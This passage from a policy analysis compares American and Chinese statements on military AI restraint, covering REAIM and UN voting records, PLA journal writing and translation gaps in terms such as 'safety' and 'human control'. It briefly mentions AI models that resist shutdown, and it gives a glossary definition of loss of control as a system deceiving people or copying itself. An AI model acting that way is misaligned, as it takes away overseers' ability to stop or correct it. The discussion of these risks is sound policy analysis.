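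The other two replies were more practical. Sun Chenghao of CISS argued that asserting human control is not enough, because in many supposedly supervised systems the person only gives formal approval. Ding and Jiang made that criticism of American forces, but Sun did not single out any country. Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy for part of the Biden administration, pointed out that outsiders can hardly tell a drone with AI software from one without it. He still wanted the two governments to try modest measures, such as notifying each other of exercises with AI-enabled systems.

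### The CISS essays of June 2026

Qi Haotian of Peking University gives American military statements the most credit of any contributor to CISS's June 2026 collection, which also appeared in English as *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Qi credits Directive 3000.09 with some real restraint and summarises the Political Declaration as a call for lawful, responsible use, with safeguards against accidents and unintended escalation. Qi does not treat the declaration as a tool for gathering allies or gaining discourse power. Qi also writes that senior American commanders have tried to signal restraint, and that Chinese positions are "not fundamentally at odds, in spirit" with American principles of responsible AI.

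Qi Haotian doubts whether any of this will make a difference. Neither side is willing to appear weak in military AI, so a deployment by one puts pressure on the other to match it, and both could "win the race but lose security". Qi considers this worse than an ordinary security dilemma because both countries hope AI will shift the balance in their favour, not just preserve what they have. If Qi is right, each government could believe the other's statements and still keep building military AI.

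Qi Haotian also thinks that nuclear pledges leave out much of the problem. AI is spreading through many parts of complex systems in which people and machines work together, so its influence goes well beyond "controlling the button". The essay applies this criticism to both countries, which is fairer than Ding and Jiang's version, directed mainly at Washington.

Sun was more hopeful about the politics and thought Trump's wish to be seen as a "peace president" was an opportunity to extend the nuclear pledge to other countries and perhaps to other powerful weapons. But Sun advised against rushing into detailed military talks and considered a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Xiao reported that many experts on both sides had similar worries, whatever their politics. Xiao asked Washington for "a shift in mindset" about China but did not ask the same of Beijing.

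### Evidence that the Chinese concern is real

Singer and colleagues at Carnegie conducted dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents to find out why China had set up its own counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in Paris in February 2025. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. In 2024, Yao told a conference in Shanghai that people were creating a far more powerful species and, if they did nothing, were "going to be eliminated". Singer and colleagues concluded that such experts had an "authentic concern" about advanced AI.

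They reached a different conclusion about the state, attributing its support for CnAISDA mainly to a wish to take part in global discussions. The association appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, did not test models, and had a website only in English. An analyst who believed that China was seeking discourse power would have expected an association much like this one.

The domestic record is better evidence of official concern. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi called for nearly the same three things in his Shanghai speech fifteen months later. So Xi did not invent the language MIRI quotes from that speech for foreign guests.

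TC260's frameworks also address Chinese developers. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that the second version, from September 2025, showed more concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that catastrophic risk has entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents like these, which don't require companies to act. China's binding rules on AI are mostly about content, such as keeping models from producing politically sensitive material.

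People who went to Shanghai in July 2026 heard less concern than Xi's speech would suggest. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report that contacts close to the regulators understood "safety" mainly as security and control of information, and that developers treated it as a matter of compliance, with loss of control largely absent from their priorities. Yet in September *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and biological risks. Perhaps senior officials and standards experts had begun to take these risks seriously before the people who apply the rules did, or perhaps official thinking was still changing. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, an interview from around the May 2026 summit, one speaker said that safety had risen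 much higher on Beijing's agenda but that leaders "haven't made up their mind".

### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics can answer that dialogues attract people who already believe in them. Someone who thought AI risk was a Western trick would be unlikely to attend fourteen rounds of talks about it. Xiao observed in those talks that experts on both sides share similar fears, but this shows little about officials who stay away. CnAISDA's founders are also a minority in Chinese AI policy, as Singer and colleagues acknowledge. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that many academic debates on the subject seem to have limited influence on policymaking. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) says that the party's political goals severely constrain what individual scientists and companies can do.

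These are good reasons not to treat Yao or Zeng as a guide to what Beijing will do. They apply less to the Politburo's summary or TC260's frameworks, which are official texts. Some concerned experts also work directly with the security authorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes a group chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, with a vice-chair from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At its first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

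The objection about the armed forces is harder to answer. CnAISDA and TC260 are civilian, and none of Zhou's four vice-chairs comes from the PLA. Qi Haotian writes that the unofficial dialogues have had "tangible policy impact", but that the next step is to overcome bureaucratic barriers and get their findings into military decisions. China's official arms control policy also pays little attention to AI as a cause of other dangers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the November 2025 white paper discussed the risk of AI helping people misuse chemicals, but did not mention risks from AI in its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues.

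Fear of losing control could still affect the PLA. A commander who worried about models that resist shutdown would have a selfish reason to insist on a working off switch. That self-interest would make China's promise of human control more believable, but it would not make the PLA want fewer autonomous weapons as long as the PLA could stop them.

The complaint about selective quotation applies to MIRI with some force, but a Chinese editor could easily write a similarly selective memo about Washington. It would quote Pentagon speeches about responsible AI, the nuclear pledge and Bessent's remark after Shenzhen, and leave out Hegseth's promise to remove bureaucratic barriers. Although every quotation would be real, the memo would give readers a poor idea of American policy in 2026.

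Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote part of the Shanghai report, agrees with the sceptics about Beijing's motives but thinks an arrangement that requires little of Beijing is still worth having if it improves on the present situation and gives each side a new way to check on the other. The Chinese contacts whom Graylin and colleagues describe had a similar doubt about Washington. They were willing to cooperate but did not expect the United States to honour its agreements.

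## What signing records, votes and military writings show

Since 2023, Washington has walked away from a text that many of its allies support and has backed a Chinese one. If American declarations existed only to build a bloc against China, Washington should have stayed loyal to them, brought its allies along and kept China out. Over the same period, Beijing has turned down a popular text that required little of it and has made a promise about its most important weapons. If Chinese initiatives existed only to gain discourse power, Beijing should have signed whatever made it look good and required little, and avoided anything that would bind the PLA.

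Both predictions are easy to refute because they include the word "only". A government that wanted both influence and safety might do any of these things, so the record can rule out the crude versions of the two readings but not the milder ones.

### Who supported what

| Text | United States | China | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | 57 states or more |
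| Political Declaration, final text, November 2023 | Author | Did not endorse | 45 states that month |
| UN resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, March 2024 | Led | Co-sponsored | Consensus |
| UN resolution on access to AI, July 2024 | Supported | Led | Consensus |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | 61 states |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Against | For, or did not vote | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstentions |
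| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Against | Not against | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstentions |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Against | Abstained | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstentions |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | 35 states at the close, 45 later |

Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gives 57 states for The Hague, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, while Reuters reported more than 60 countries. The figure for the Political Declaration comes from the South China Morning Post. The host governments published the totals for Seoul and A Coruña.

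The United Nations press release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) reports the December 2025 votes. It lists the states that voted against each resolution but not those that voted for it. For the resolution on military AI, it also lists the states that abstained. China is on neither list, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. For the resolution on nuclear command, the press release lists only the nine states that voted against. China is not among them, so it may have voted in favour, abstained or not voted.

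The two UN resolutions of 2024 are the clearest case of mutual support. China was one of 123 co-sponsors of the American text, and the United States supported the Chinese one, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. Both texts concern civilian AI, and neither would have restricted any military. Large powers also find it awkward to object when nearly everyone else agrees. Still, China could have let the American resolution pass without adding its name.

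### Seoul, September 2024

On 10 September 2024 the second REAIM summit ended with a non-binding Blueprint for Action. Over 90 states sent representatives and 61 supported the document, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The United States supported it, but China did not. Fortune ran an Agence France-Presse story under the headline *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), and GZERO Media (2024) described the Blueprint as a promise to keep nuclear weapons solely in human control.

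The Blueprint, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), has twenty points and contains no ban. The second half of the fifth point covers nuclear weapons, after a passage on stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction. There the endorsing states call it "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. The other points cover international law, testing, training, data, help for developing countries and further talks. China also declined to endorse these, which a reader who saw only the headline would not have known.

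Both news stories replaced the words "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" in the nuclear clause with an ellipsis, which makes the clause sound simpler and more absolute. The omitted words determine its scope. An analyst using AI to judge whether a radar signal is a missile might be informing a decision, so the clause plausibly covers parts of early warning and intelligence as well as the order to fire.

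China gave no public reason for staying out. At a press conference the next day, a Chinese television reporter asked about the summit, and foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the delegation had explained China's principles: prudence, AI for good, putting people first, agile governance and multilateralism. The transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), does not mention the Blueprint. Fox News (2024) noticed the omission. The state tabloid Global Times complained in *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) that foreign media had "hyped" the matter, but it did not explain the decision either.

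The speech by the head of the delegation, Ma Shengkun, makes the decision more puzzling. Ma asked all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent, avoid miscalculation and prevent an arms race. He also recommended risk assessment, training and protective measures. The Blueprint includes most of this in similar words.

The nuclear clause might have put Beijing off, and so might two other passages. In the sixth point, the endorsing states support controls to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI. A Chinese official could easily read this as an argument for American export controls, even though the same point protects access to civilian AI. The nineteenth point lists the American-led Political Declaration among the initiatives that states acknowledge. These are guesses from the text, and Beijing may have objected for reasons unrelated to the wording, such as South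 Korea's alliance with the United States or the organisers' decision not to invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

In November, 67 days after the summit closed, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, treated that agreement and the Seoul clause as signs of a growing consensus. The agreement makes the September headline a poor guide to Chinese policy. If Beijing had wanted to leave room for a machine to launch its missiles, it would have had no reason to tell Biden otherwise so soon afterwards.

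But the agreement does not show that China would have accepted the Seoul clause on its own. The leaders spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Blueprint also covers actions that inform that decision, so China may have found the narrower promise easier to make. It may also have preferred to make the promise directly to Washington, in a statement that treated the two countries as equals, or it may have changed its mind. GZERO Media recalled that the White House had earlier described a Chinese refusal, which fits a change of position somewhat better than an objection to the Seoul wording. Nobody in Beijing has said which explanation is right.

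### A Coruña, February 2026

The third summit helps test the guesses about why China did not endorse the Seoul text. Its outcome document, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), has no nuclear clause, no passage about irresponsible actors and no mention of the Political Declaration, but China still declined to endorse it. None of those three passages in the Seoul text can therefore fully explain why China endorsed neither document, though any of them could have mattered in 2024.

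The endorsing states describe the document as a step from principles to practice. They recommend audit trails, legal reviews of new weapons, regular risk assessments and a named official in each government responsible for the subject. They say software that helps commanders decide should "support, not replace" human judgement. They suggest that countries share information about national policies, explore visits to research centres and consider arrangements for communication in a crisis. They also warn that AI might improve faster than methods for checking it, and mention superintelligence by name.

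Hardly any of this would constrain a military. States share only "appropriate" information, visits take place "where feasible and consistent with national security", and every measure on the list is voluntary, so a government that cared only about its reputation could have signed without changing anything.

The United States and China both declined to sign the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Geopolitechs relays an explanation from Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang, who said that 85 countries attended and 35 signed. According to Jin, Washington did not want to write standards with countries like China and preferred to make rules in small circles of allies. The list of endorsers does not fit that explanation. It now has 45 countries, including 28 US treaty allies such as Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia, but not China. By signing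 in February 2026, Washington could have joined a set of rules that its allies supported and China did not.

The list also includes Pakistan, which works closely with China and became a founding member of WAICO that July. Countries close to Washington or Beijing seem to have acted without waiting for that capital's example.

Jin also offers two reasons that apply to both countries. Nobody can verify compliance with rules on secret military software, so each side fears that the other would cheat, and the text was too general to deal with dangers such as misjudgement on the battlefield. Both points are true, but they also applied to the 2023 Call to Action, which both governments endorsed, so something else must have changed between The Hague and A Coruña.

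The obvious change for the United States was its government, while for China it may have been the growing detail of the texts. The 2023 statement was modest and general, and the documents of 2024 and 2026 contained longer lists of measures for armed forces to take. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation in A Coruña, told the summit that China would advance the "intelligentization" of its forces, the PLA's word for bringing AI into every part of warfare, but would not join an arms race and would keep its policy transparent. A government planning to expand its military use of AI could accept general principles more easily than a list of specific measures.

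### The votes at the United Nations

In 2024 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain. A year later it voted against a similar one, alongside Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The second resolution set up a three-day meeting to exchange views and urged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI. American diplomats repeated Kratsios's objection to "centralized control" of AI and extended it to American forces. In their *Explanation of vote*, they called the United States the "gold standard" for the use of AI and said they welcomed talks on the subject outside the UN.

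Three months later, the United States also declined to endorse the REAIM declaration in A Coruña. REAIM is outside the UN, so the objection to UN control explains the vote but not this decision. The two may be linked, because the states that endorsed the declaration took note of the two UN resolutions on military AI, including the one Washington had opposed. The meeting that had worried the American delegation took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as an "informal exchange" among governments and nongovernmental organisations, which is far from centralised control.

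China has used the UN process to promote its own positions. *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, its submission under the 2024 resolution, repeats its 2021 appeals for human control and against seeking absolute military advantage, and asks countries to reduce incidental casualties and assess risks in advance. It also accepts that countries will develop "legitimate defence capabilities" (正当国防能力), a description every army would apply to its own programmes.

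A vote on nuclear command shows how easy such records are to misread. The Assembly's December 2025 resolution demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it. Yet Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit, and the United States had endorsed the Blueprint's nuclear clause and made the same promise to Xi. A headline saying that Washington, London and Paris had refused to keep AI away from nuclear weapons would have been as unfair as the 2024 headline about China. States vote against resolutions because of a preamble, a sponsor or a single verb. This one made a demand of nuclear powers "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and most of those powers dislike being told what to do on that subject.

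The vote on autonomous weapons is more damaging to China's case. The Assembly called on the states that meet in Geneva to complete a set of elements for an agreement, "with a view to future negotiations". China says it wants a legally binding ban on weapons it considers unacceptable, but it abstained, perhaps because of its old demand that states agree on definitions first.

The United States voted against the same resolution, so it did more than China to obstruct a treaty. In November 2026 the Geneva talks ended with only an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had wanted to start negotiating binding rules.

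The mutual support of 2024 has not lasted on the civilian side either. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved a forty-member scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). On 25 November a UN committee passed a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* reports objections from both the European Union and the United States, so resistance to a larger UN role now extends beyond the United States.

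### What Chinese military specialists write

China's foreign ministry led the delegations to Seoul and A Coruña, so signatures are weak evidence of what the PLA thinks. Military journals are a better source. The most detailed English-language study of them is *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Bresnick read 130 Chinese-language articles on AI and future war published from 2020 to 2022. Bresnick told Lawfare that the aim was to replace speculation about Chinese views with what Chinese experts tell each other.

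Bresnick concentrated on the 59 articles that discuss obstacles to military AI, and recorded the concerns about the technology and the recommendations in each. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the articles, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. For most of the remaining 11, the journals gave no affiliation. More than three-quarters of the 59 articles appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other parts of the government.

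Many of these specialists distrusted the AI of the time. They wrote that nobody could fully explain its outputs, that an enemy could fool it with altered data, and that it could not tell soldiers from civilians. Some feared that commanders would rely on it too much. Others warned that people might lose control of AI systems, which could escalate a conflict, or that opaque algorithms would be dangerous in nuclear command and early warning. In a later summary, CSET reported that many of the experts feared rapid and possibly nuclear escalation.

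They also worried about falling short, and most thought the United States was ahead. China has not fought a war in over four decades, so the PLA has little combat data for training its systems, and its exercises are a poor substitute. Writers at a naval academy in Dalian complained that some military data existed only on paper.

These articles count against the American belief that China has no qualms about replacing people with machines. Specialists wrote them in Chinese for other specialists and had little reason to put on a show for foreigners, so the concern about control, at least in the journals, is not propaganda.

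The specialists' concerns were mostly about engineering, though. They wanted AI that worked, and they usually proposed to address its failures with more research, better data and closer teamwork between people and machines. Only a few called for caution or restrictions. Despite their fears about stability, the specialists generally favoured developing AI weapons because they saw AI as China's best chance of catching up with or overtaking the United States. Many expected future battlefields to have fewer people and more autonomous systems. An officer with these views would support human control while the machines were unreliable, but might support it less as they improved.

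The sample also has limits, most of which Bresnick acknowledges. It includes only the 59 articles that discussed obstacles, so it cannot show how common such worries are among Chinese specialists. Bresnick also counted some recommendations as signs of weakness, since openly criticising the PLA can damage a career. Censorship may have removed other views, and nobody outside China can tell how much influence the writers have. The articles are also now four to six years old. It was reasonable in 2022 to write that AI could handle only narrow tasks with clear rules, but it no longer is, and Chinese officers may have revised their opinions.

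Newer CSET research on PLA purchasing draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. Earlier CSET work had found the PLA acquiring AI for intelligence analysis, information warfare, maintenance, navigation and target recognition. Any doubts expressed in the journal articles did not stop the purchases. Most of these uses are compatible with China's promises, however. Software that predicts engine failure does not threaten human control, and even software that recognises targets can leave the decision to fire with a person, though contract notices seldom show who makes that decision.

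### How the two predictions fare

The record contradicts the bloc-building prediction. In 2023 the Biden administration endorsed the Call to Action together with China, and in 2024 it accepted Chinese co-sponsorship of its UN resolution and supported China's. It could not have excluded China from the General Assembly, but it could have withheld support for the Chinese resolution. The Trump administration then did not join its allies in endorsing the A Coruña document, and it voted with Russia and North Korea at the UN.

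A defender of the Chinese view could reply that Biden was building a bloc and Trump neglected it. The bloc-building charge would then still apply to the Political Declaration, which China never endorsed, but the defender would have to concede that the bloc was one administration's project. Zhu and Su's other charge, that Washington wants to be the model for everyone else, is better supported. American diplomats were still calling their country the gold standard in the speech rejecting the resolution.

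The prediction about China is more accurate, but only in its second half. China has supported general or civilian texts, stayed out of those with detailed recommendations for armed forces, and abstained on autonomous weapons. This is roughly what an American sceptic would expect of a government protecting the PLA's freedom to build military AI. The exception is the agreement with Biden on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, although that was an easy promise for leaders who did not want to hand the decision to a machine.

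China did not sign the Seoul or A Coruña texts, which does not fit the first half of the claim, that Beijing signs whatever is easy and flattering. Both texts were vague enough that signing would have committed China to very little, and staying out in 2024 brought it a week of bad headlines while the United States took the credit. China had signed the text from The Hague and co-sponsored the American resolution, so a refusal to sign other people's texts in pursuit of discourse power does not explain the pattern well either. The pattern looks more like caution about military commitments than a search for approval.

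China's own explanation has a similar problem, because American leadership can't have been the only obstacle. Chinese officials and commentators object to rules that Washington writes for its friends. But China stayed out both in Seoul, where the United States was among the endorsers, and in A Coruña, where the United States was absent and the text did not mention the Political Declaration. Beijing could still have seen a Western club in A Coruña, since American allies made up most of the endorsers.

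## Words that do not carry the same meaning in English and Chinese

Many people who interpret restraint statements read them in translation. Several key words have no exact equivalent in the other language, so the translator has to choose an approximate one, and readers can mistake the translator's choice for the government's.

| Chinese | Pinyin | Usual English | What the English loses |
|---|---|---|---|
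| 安全 | *anquan* | "safety" or "security" | The Chinese word covers both, so the English is more specific than the original |
| 可控 | *kekong* | "controllable" | Officials use it of text that stays within the rules as well as of machines that people can stop |
| 人类控制 | *renlei kongzhi* | "human control" | Chinese specialists include human judgment in it, while American officials have often preferred "judgment" to "control" |
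| 负责任 | *fuzeren* | "responsible" | It usually describes a state's attitude, not a programme of tests and reviews |
| 失控 | *shikong* | "loss of control" | It can include terrorists learning from an AI system that works normally |

### One word for safety and security

Chinese engineers use the same word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". Zhao (2026), a researcher at Wuhan University, distinguishes the two by the direction of the harm. Safety engineers try to stop a system from harming the people and things around it, while security engineers try to stop people from attacking or misusing the system. In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not all *anquan* is the same"), Zhao proposes that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保), a word for guarding and protection, for security.

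Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers have dealt with every hazard on their list. An attacker gets past the check on software updates and changes how the car detects obstacles. This is a security failure that makes the car unsafe. If the reviewers have only one word for safety and security, they may ask whether the hazard list is complete but never ask for evidence that the update check works. The same could happen in a review of an armed drone.

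Zhao thinks Chinese researchers know the difference between safety and security well, but have to explain it each time because the usual Chinese word covers both. An American would therefore be wrong to conclude that Chinese officials cannot tell an accident from an attack. The confusion also affects Chinese readers of English. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to emphasise national security and crime. A Chinese translator who followed the usual practice would translate both names the same way.

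For a full example, take a phrase from the Global AI Governance Initiative that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2024), a state research institute, quotes in *人工智能风险治理报告*. The Initiative asks for work to 不断提升人工智能技术的安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性 (*buduan tisheng rengong zhineng jishu de anquanxing, kekaoxing, kekongxing, gongpingxing*). The ending *xing* (性) makes each word a noun, much as "-ity" does in English. Two translations are possible:

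- "Keep making AI technology safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer."
- "Keep strengthening the security of AI technology, and its reliability, controllability and fairness."

The Chinese word anquan (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". If a Chinese statement on AI is translated with "safety", an American reader will think of accident prevention, with engineers who test a system, find its faults and make sure that someone can switch it off. If it is translated with "security", the same reader may think of state security, with a government that protects its models and networks from foreign enemies and keeps information under its own control. The same word "controllability" then takes on a political tone.

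The context slightly favours the first version, because reliability and fairness are qualities of a well-made system. But the second is also a valid translation, and it better fits what "safety" meant to Graylin and colleagues' contacts close to the regulators. The drafters probably meant both and didn't need to choose.

Chinese institutions do not translate 安全 (*anquan*) consistently either. China's 2022 working paper on autonomous weapons says they should be 安全、可靠、可控 (*anquan, kekao, kekong*). Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) quotes an English version that reads "secure, reliable, manageable". TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2025 applies the same six characters to AI technology in general, and Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) translates them as "safe, reliable, and controllable".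 An American reader comparing only the English versions could conclude that Beijing had shifted from protecting its weapons to preventing accidents and had become stricter about control, although the Chinese wording is the same in both documents.

A connection that is obvious in Chinese can also be lost in English. In her June 2026 essay, Xiao Qian of CISS calls for cooperation on AI *anquan* and warns against excessive *anquanhua* (安全化), which means treating a subject as a matter of *anquan*. In the English version from Xiao and colleagues, these become "AI safety" and "securitisation". Chinese readers see the same word in both her call for cooperation and her warning.

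### Control, judgment and responsibility

*Kekong* combines *ke* (可), "can", with *kong* (控), "control". When Chinese diplomats apply it to weapons, "controllable" is a fair translation. But TC260's framework also recommends filtering AI models' inputs and outputs to ensure the *kekong* of the content they generate. Here the word refers to control over a model's output, so a chatbot could be fully *kekong* in this sense even if nobody had considered how to shut it down.

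China's most important promise about war is that weapons will stay under *renlei kongzhi* (人类控制), "human control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 instead calls for "appropriate" human judgment. Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su trace this preference to the early UN talks on autonomous weapons, where American delegates spoke of "human judgement" rather than "human control". In April 2018 the delegation explained that "appropriate" meant that no fixed level suited every case, and cited defences such as Phalanx, a ship's gun that helps people hit incoming fire. The United States and its allies gradually accepted "human control" under pressure from campaign groups and developing countries. But in June 2021 five of them, including the United States, were still stressing "human judgement" in a joint paper.

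The two terms can lead to different results. Suppose a commander studies an area, finds only enemy vehicles there and launches a drone that will choose one of them as its target. If the drone then loses its radio link, the commander has exercised judgment, but nobody can stop the drone. The drone might satisfy the American rule, but it would not meet China's condition that people must be able to suspend an "acceptable" autonomous weapon at any time.

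"Control" and "judgment" both translate easily into Chinese, and American delegates argued about the two words with other governments that were using English, so the problem is not mainly one of translation. In his June 2026 essay in Chinese, Qi Haotian writes *renlei panduan* (人类判断) for the Pentagon's "human judgment" and *renlei kongzhi* for China's "human control". He sees no fundamental conflict between the two countries' principles.

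In the headline of a bilingual statement from March 2026, China's Ministry of National Defense asks that military AI be *you ren zhudao* (由人主导), literally "led by people", and translates this as "human primacy". Someone who leads can still delegate a great deal, so the phrase is looser than a promise that people will be able to stop every weapon. In the same headline, the ministry translates *shikong* (失控) as "technological runaway", so an American who searched English versions of Chinese statements for "loss of control" would miss it.

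"Responsible", or *fuzeren* (负责任), seems to be the easiest word in the group. A Chinese government committee published principles for "developing responsible AI" in June 2019, and the Tsinghua specialists cite them in the Chinese edition of their 2024 glossary. Americans did not introduce the word to Chinese AI policy, so when Zhu and Su objected in 2023 that Washington was building a "responsible AI" image, they were objecting to how Washington used the phrase.

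"Responsible" has different meanings in the two countries' military statements. In China's, it usually describes how states, especially major powers, should behave, as in "a prudent and responsible attitude". The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for "responsible AI" assigns people duties in testing, accountability reviews and technical safety. It is much easier to check whether the Pentagon carried out a test than whether a state had the right attitude. Because Chinese writers use *fuzeren* for both meanings, the two positions look closer in Chinese than they are.

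### Why there are two glossaries

Early in their unofficial talks, the Brookings and CISS teams found they lacked shared definitions. Brookings (2025) calls this a "limiting factor" in the teams' understanding of each other's views on critical questions. The teams wrote their parallel glossaries in response.

The teams share a list of terms, but each side writes its own definitions. China Daily called the result a "shared glossary" that provides a common framework, which makes it sound like an agreement. A single set of definitions would have required compromise wording that neither government used, and would have hidden the differences the teams wanted to find.

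Both sides published their first glossaries on 30 August 2024. In February 2025 they met in Munich, where they proposed twenty AI risk terms and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American definitions appeared on 15 March and the Chinese ones a week later. On 20 January 2026 Brookings added another term, apparently "dual-use technology", and Tsinghua CISS released a longer study of "loss of control".

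None of the definitions is official. The American experts took theirs from government publications where they could, and accept that official policy overrides their definitions. Fourteen people wrote the first Chinese glossary, including two scholars from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. Like articles in PLA journals, the glossary's definitions show how some military specialists think but do not bind the PLA.

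| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | People make informed, conscious decisions to use a weapon, know enough to ensure that the use is lawful, and have a tested weapon and proper training | People give the final confirmation at key points, such as when checking a target, locking on to it and before striking |
| Controllability | People can understand, regulate and manage how an AI system decides and what it produces | People apply their judgment from research through to use, can intervene in or stop the system, and bear final responsibility |
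| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself | An AI system does not work towards the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene |

The American and Chinese definitions of "meaningful human control" are each stricter than the other in one respect. A commander who launched a drone at a group of enemy vehicles could meet the American definition, given enough information and a well-tested weapon. The Chinese definition would also require someone to confirm the drone's choice of target before it fired. But an officer who confirms a strike in two seconds, knowing almost nothing about the target, meets the literal Chinese definition. The same strike would fail the American definition because the officer's decision was uninformed.

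The Chinese specialists note that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term and comes from scholars' papers. They translate it as *you mudi de renlei kongzhi* (有目的的人类控制), "purposeful human control", although Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su had used the more natural *you yiyi de* (有意义的), "meaningful", in their CISS report a year and a half earlier. An officer who deliberately presses a button exercises purposeful control, even if that control is not meaningful.

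The American and Chinese experts are closer on "controllability" than their wording suggests. Only the Chinese experts mention the power to stop a system under this term, but the American experts put the ability to switch off a misbehaving system under a separate term, "governability", which they took from the Pentagon's principles. The Chinese experts treat "controllability" and "human control" as two names for the same thing, and they include human judgment in the definition.

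The American experts use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer direct or oversee the system. The Chinese definition, by Li Qiang of the China University of Political Science and Law, also covers a system that fails to follow its intended goals, even if an operator could shut it down at once. Li found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and built one partly from TC260's framework. Following that framework, Li also includes extremists using an AI system to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Specialists writing in English usually call this misuse, because the system is doing what dangerous people ask it to do.

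This could matter for the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026. If an American official asked whether China had seen any "loss of control", a Chinese counterpart using Li's definition might report a terrorist's conversations with a chatbot, and the American might think a model had escaped.

Li also suggests applying to AI systems two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. Under these tests, a commander who planned a drone swarm's mission but did not order one of its strikes would have overall control of the swarm, but not effective control of that strike. A government that promises "human control" could mean either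 kind of control.

Some American terms had no close Chinese match. In American doctrine, a "decision point" is the time and place at which a commander expects to make a key decision. The Chinese specialists offered *dingxia juexin* (定下决心), roughly "to settle one's resolve". In their definition, a commander receives an order, works out what the superior intends, judges the situation and then decides. Officers discussing where AI should stay out of decisions would need to know whether they meant a planned moment for a decision or the act of deciding under a superior's orders.

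### "Strategic stability" in May 2026

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to build "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The American experts in the Brookings dialogue define strategic stability as an "impermanent condition" in which neither side has a rational reason to start using military force against the other. This stability depends on weapons and incentives and can disappear if a new technology makes attacking first look attractive.

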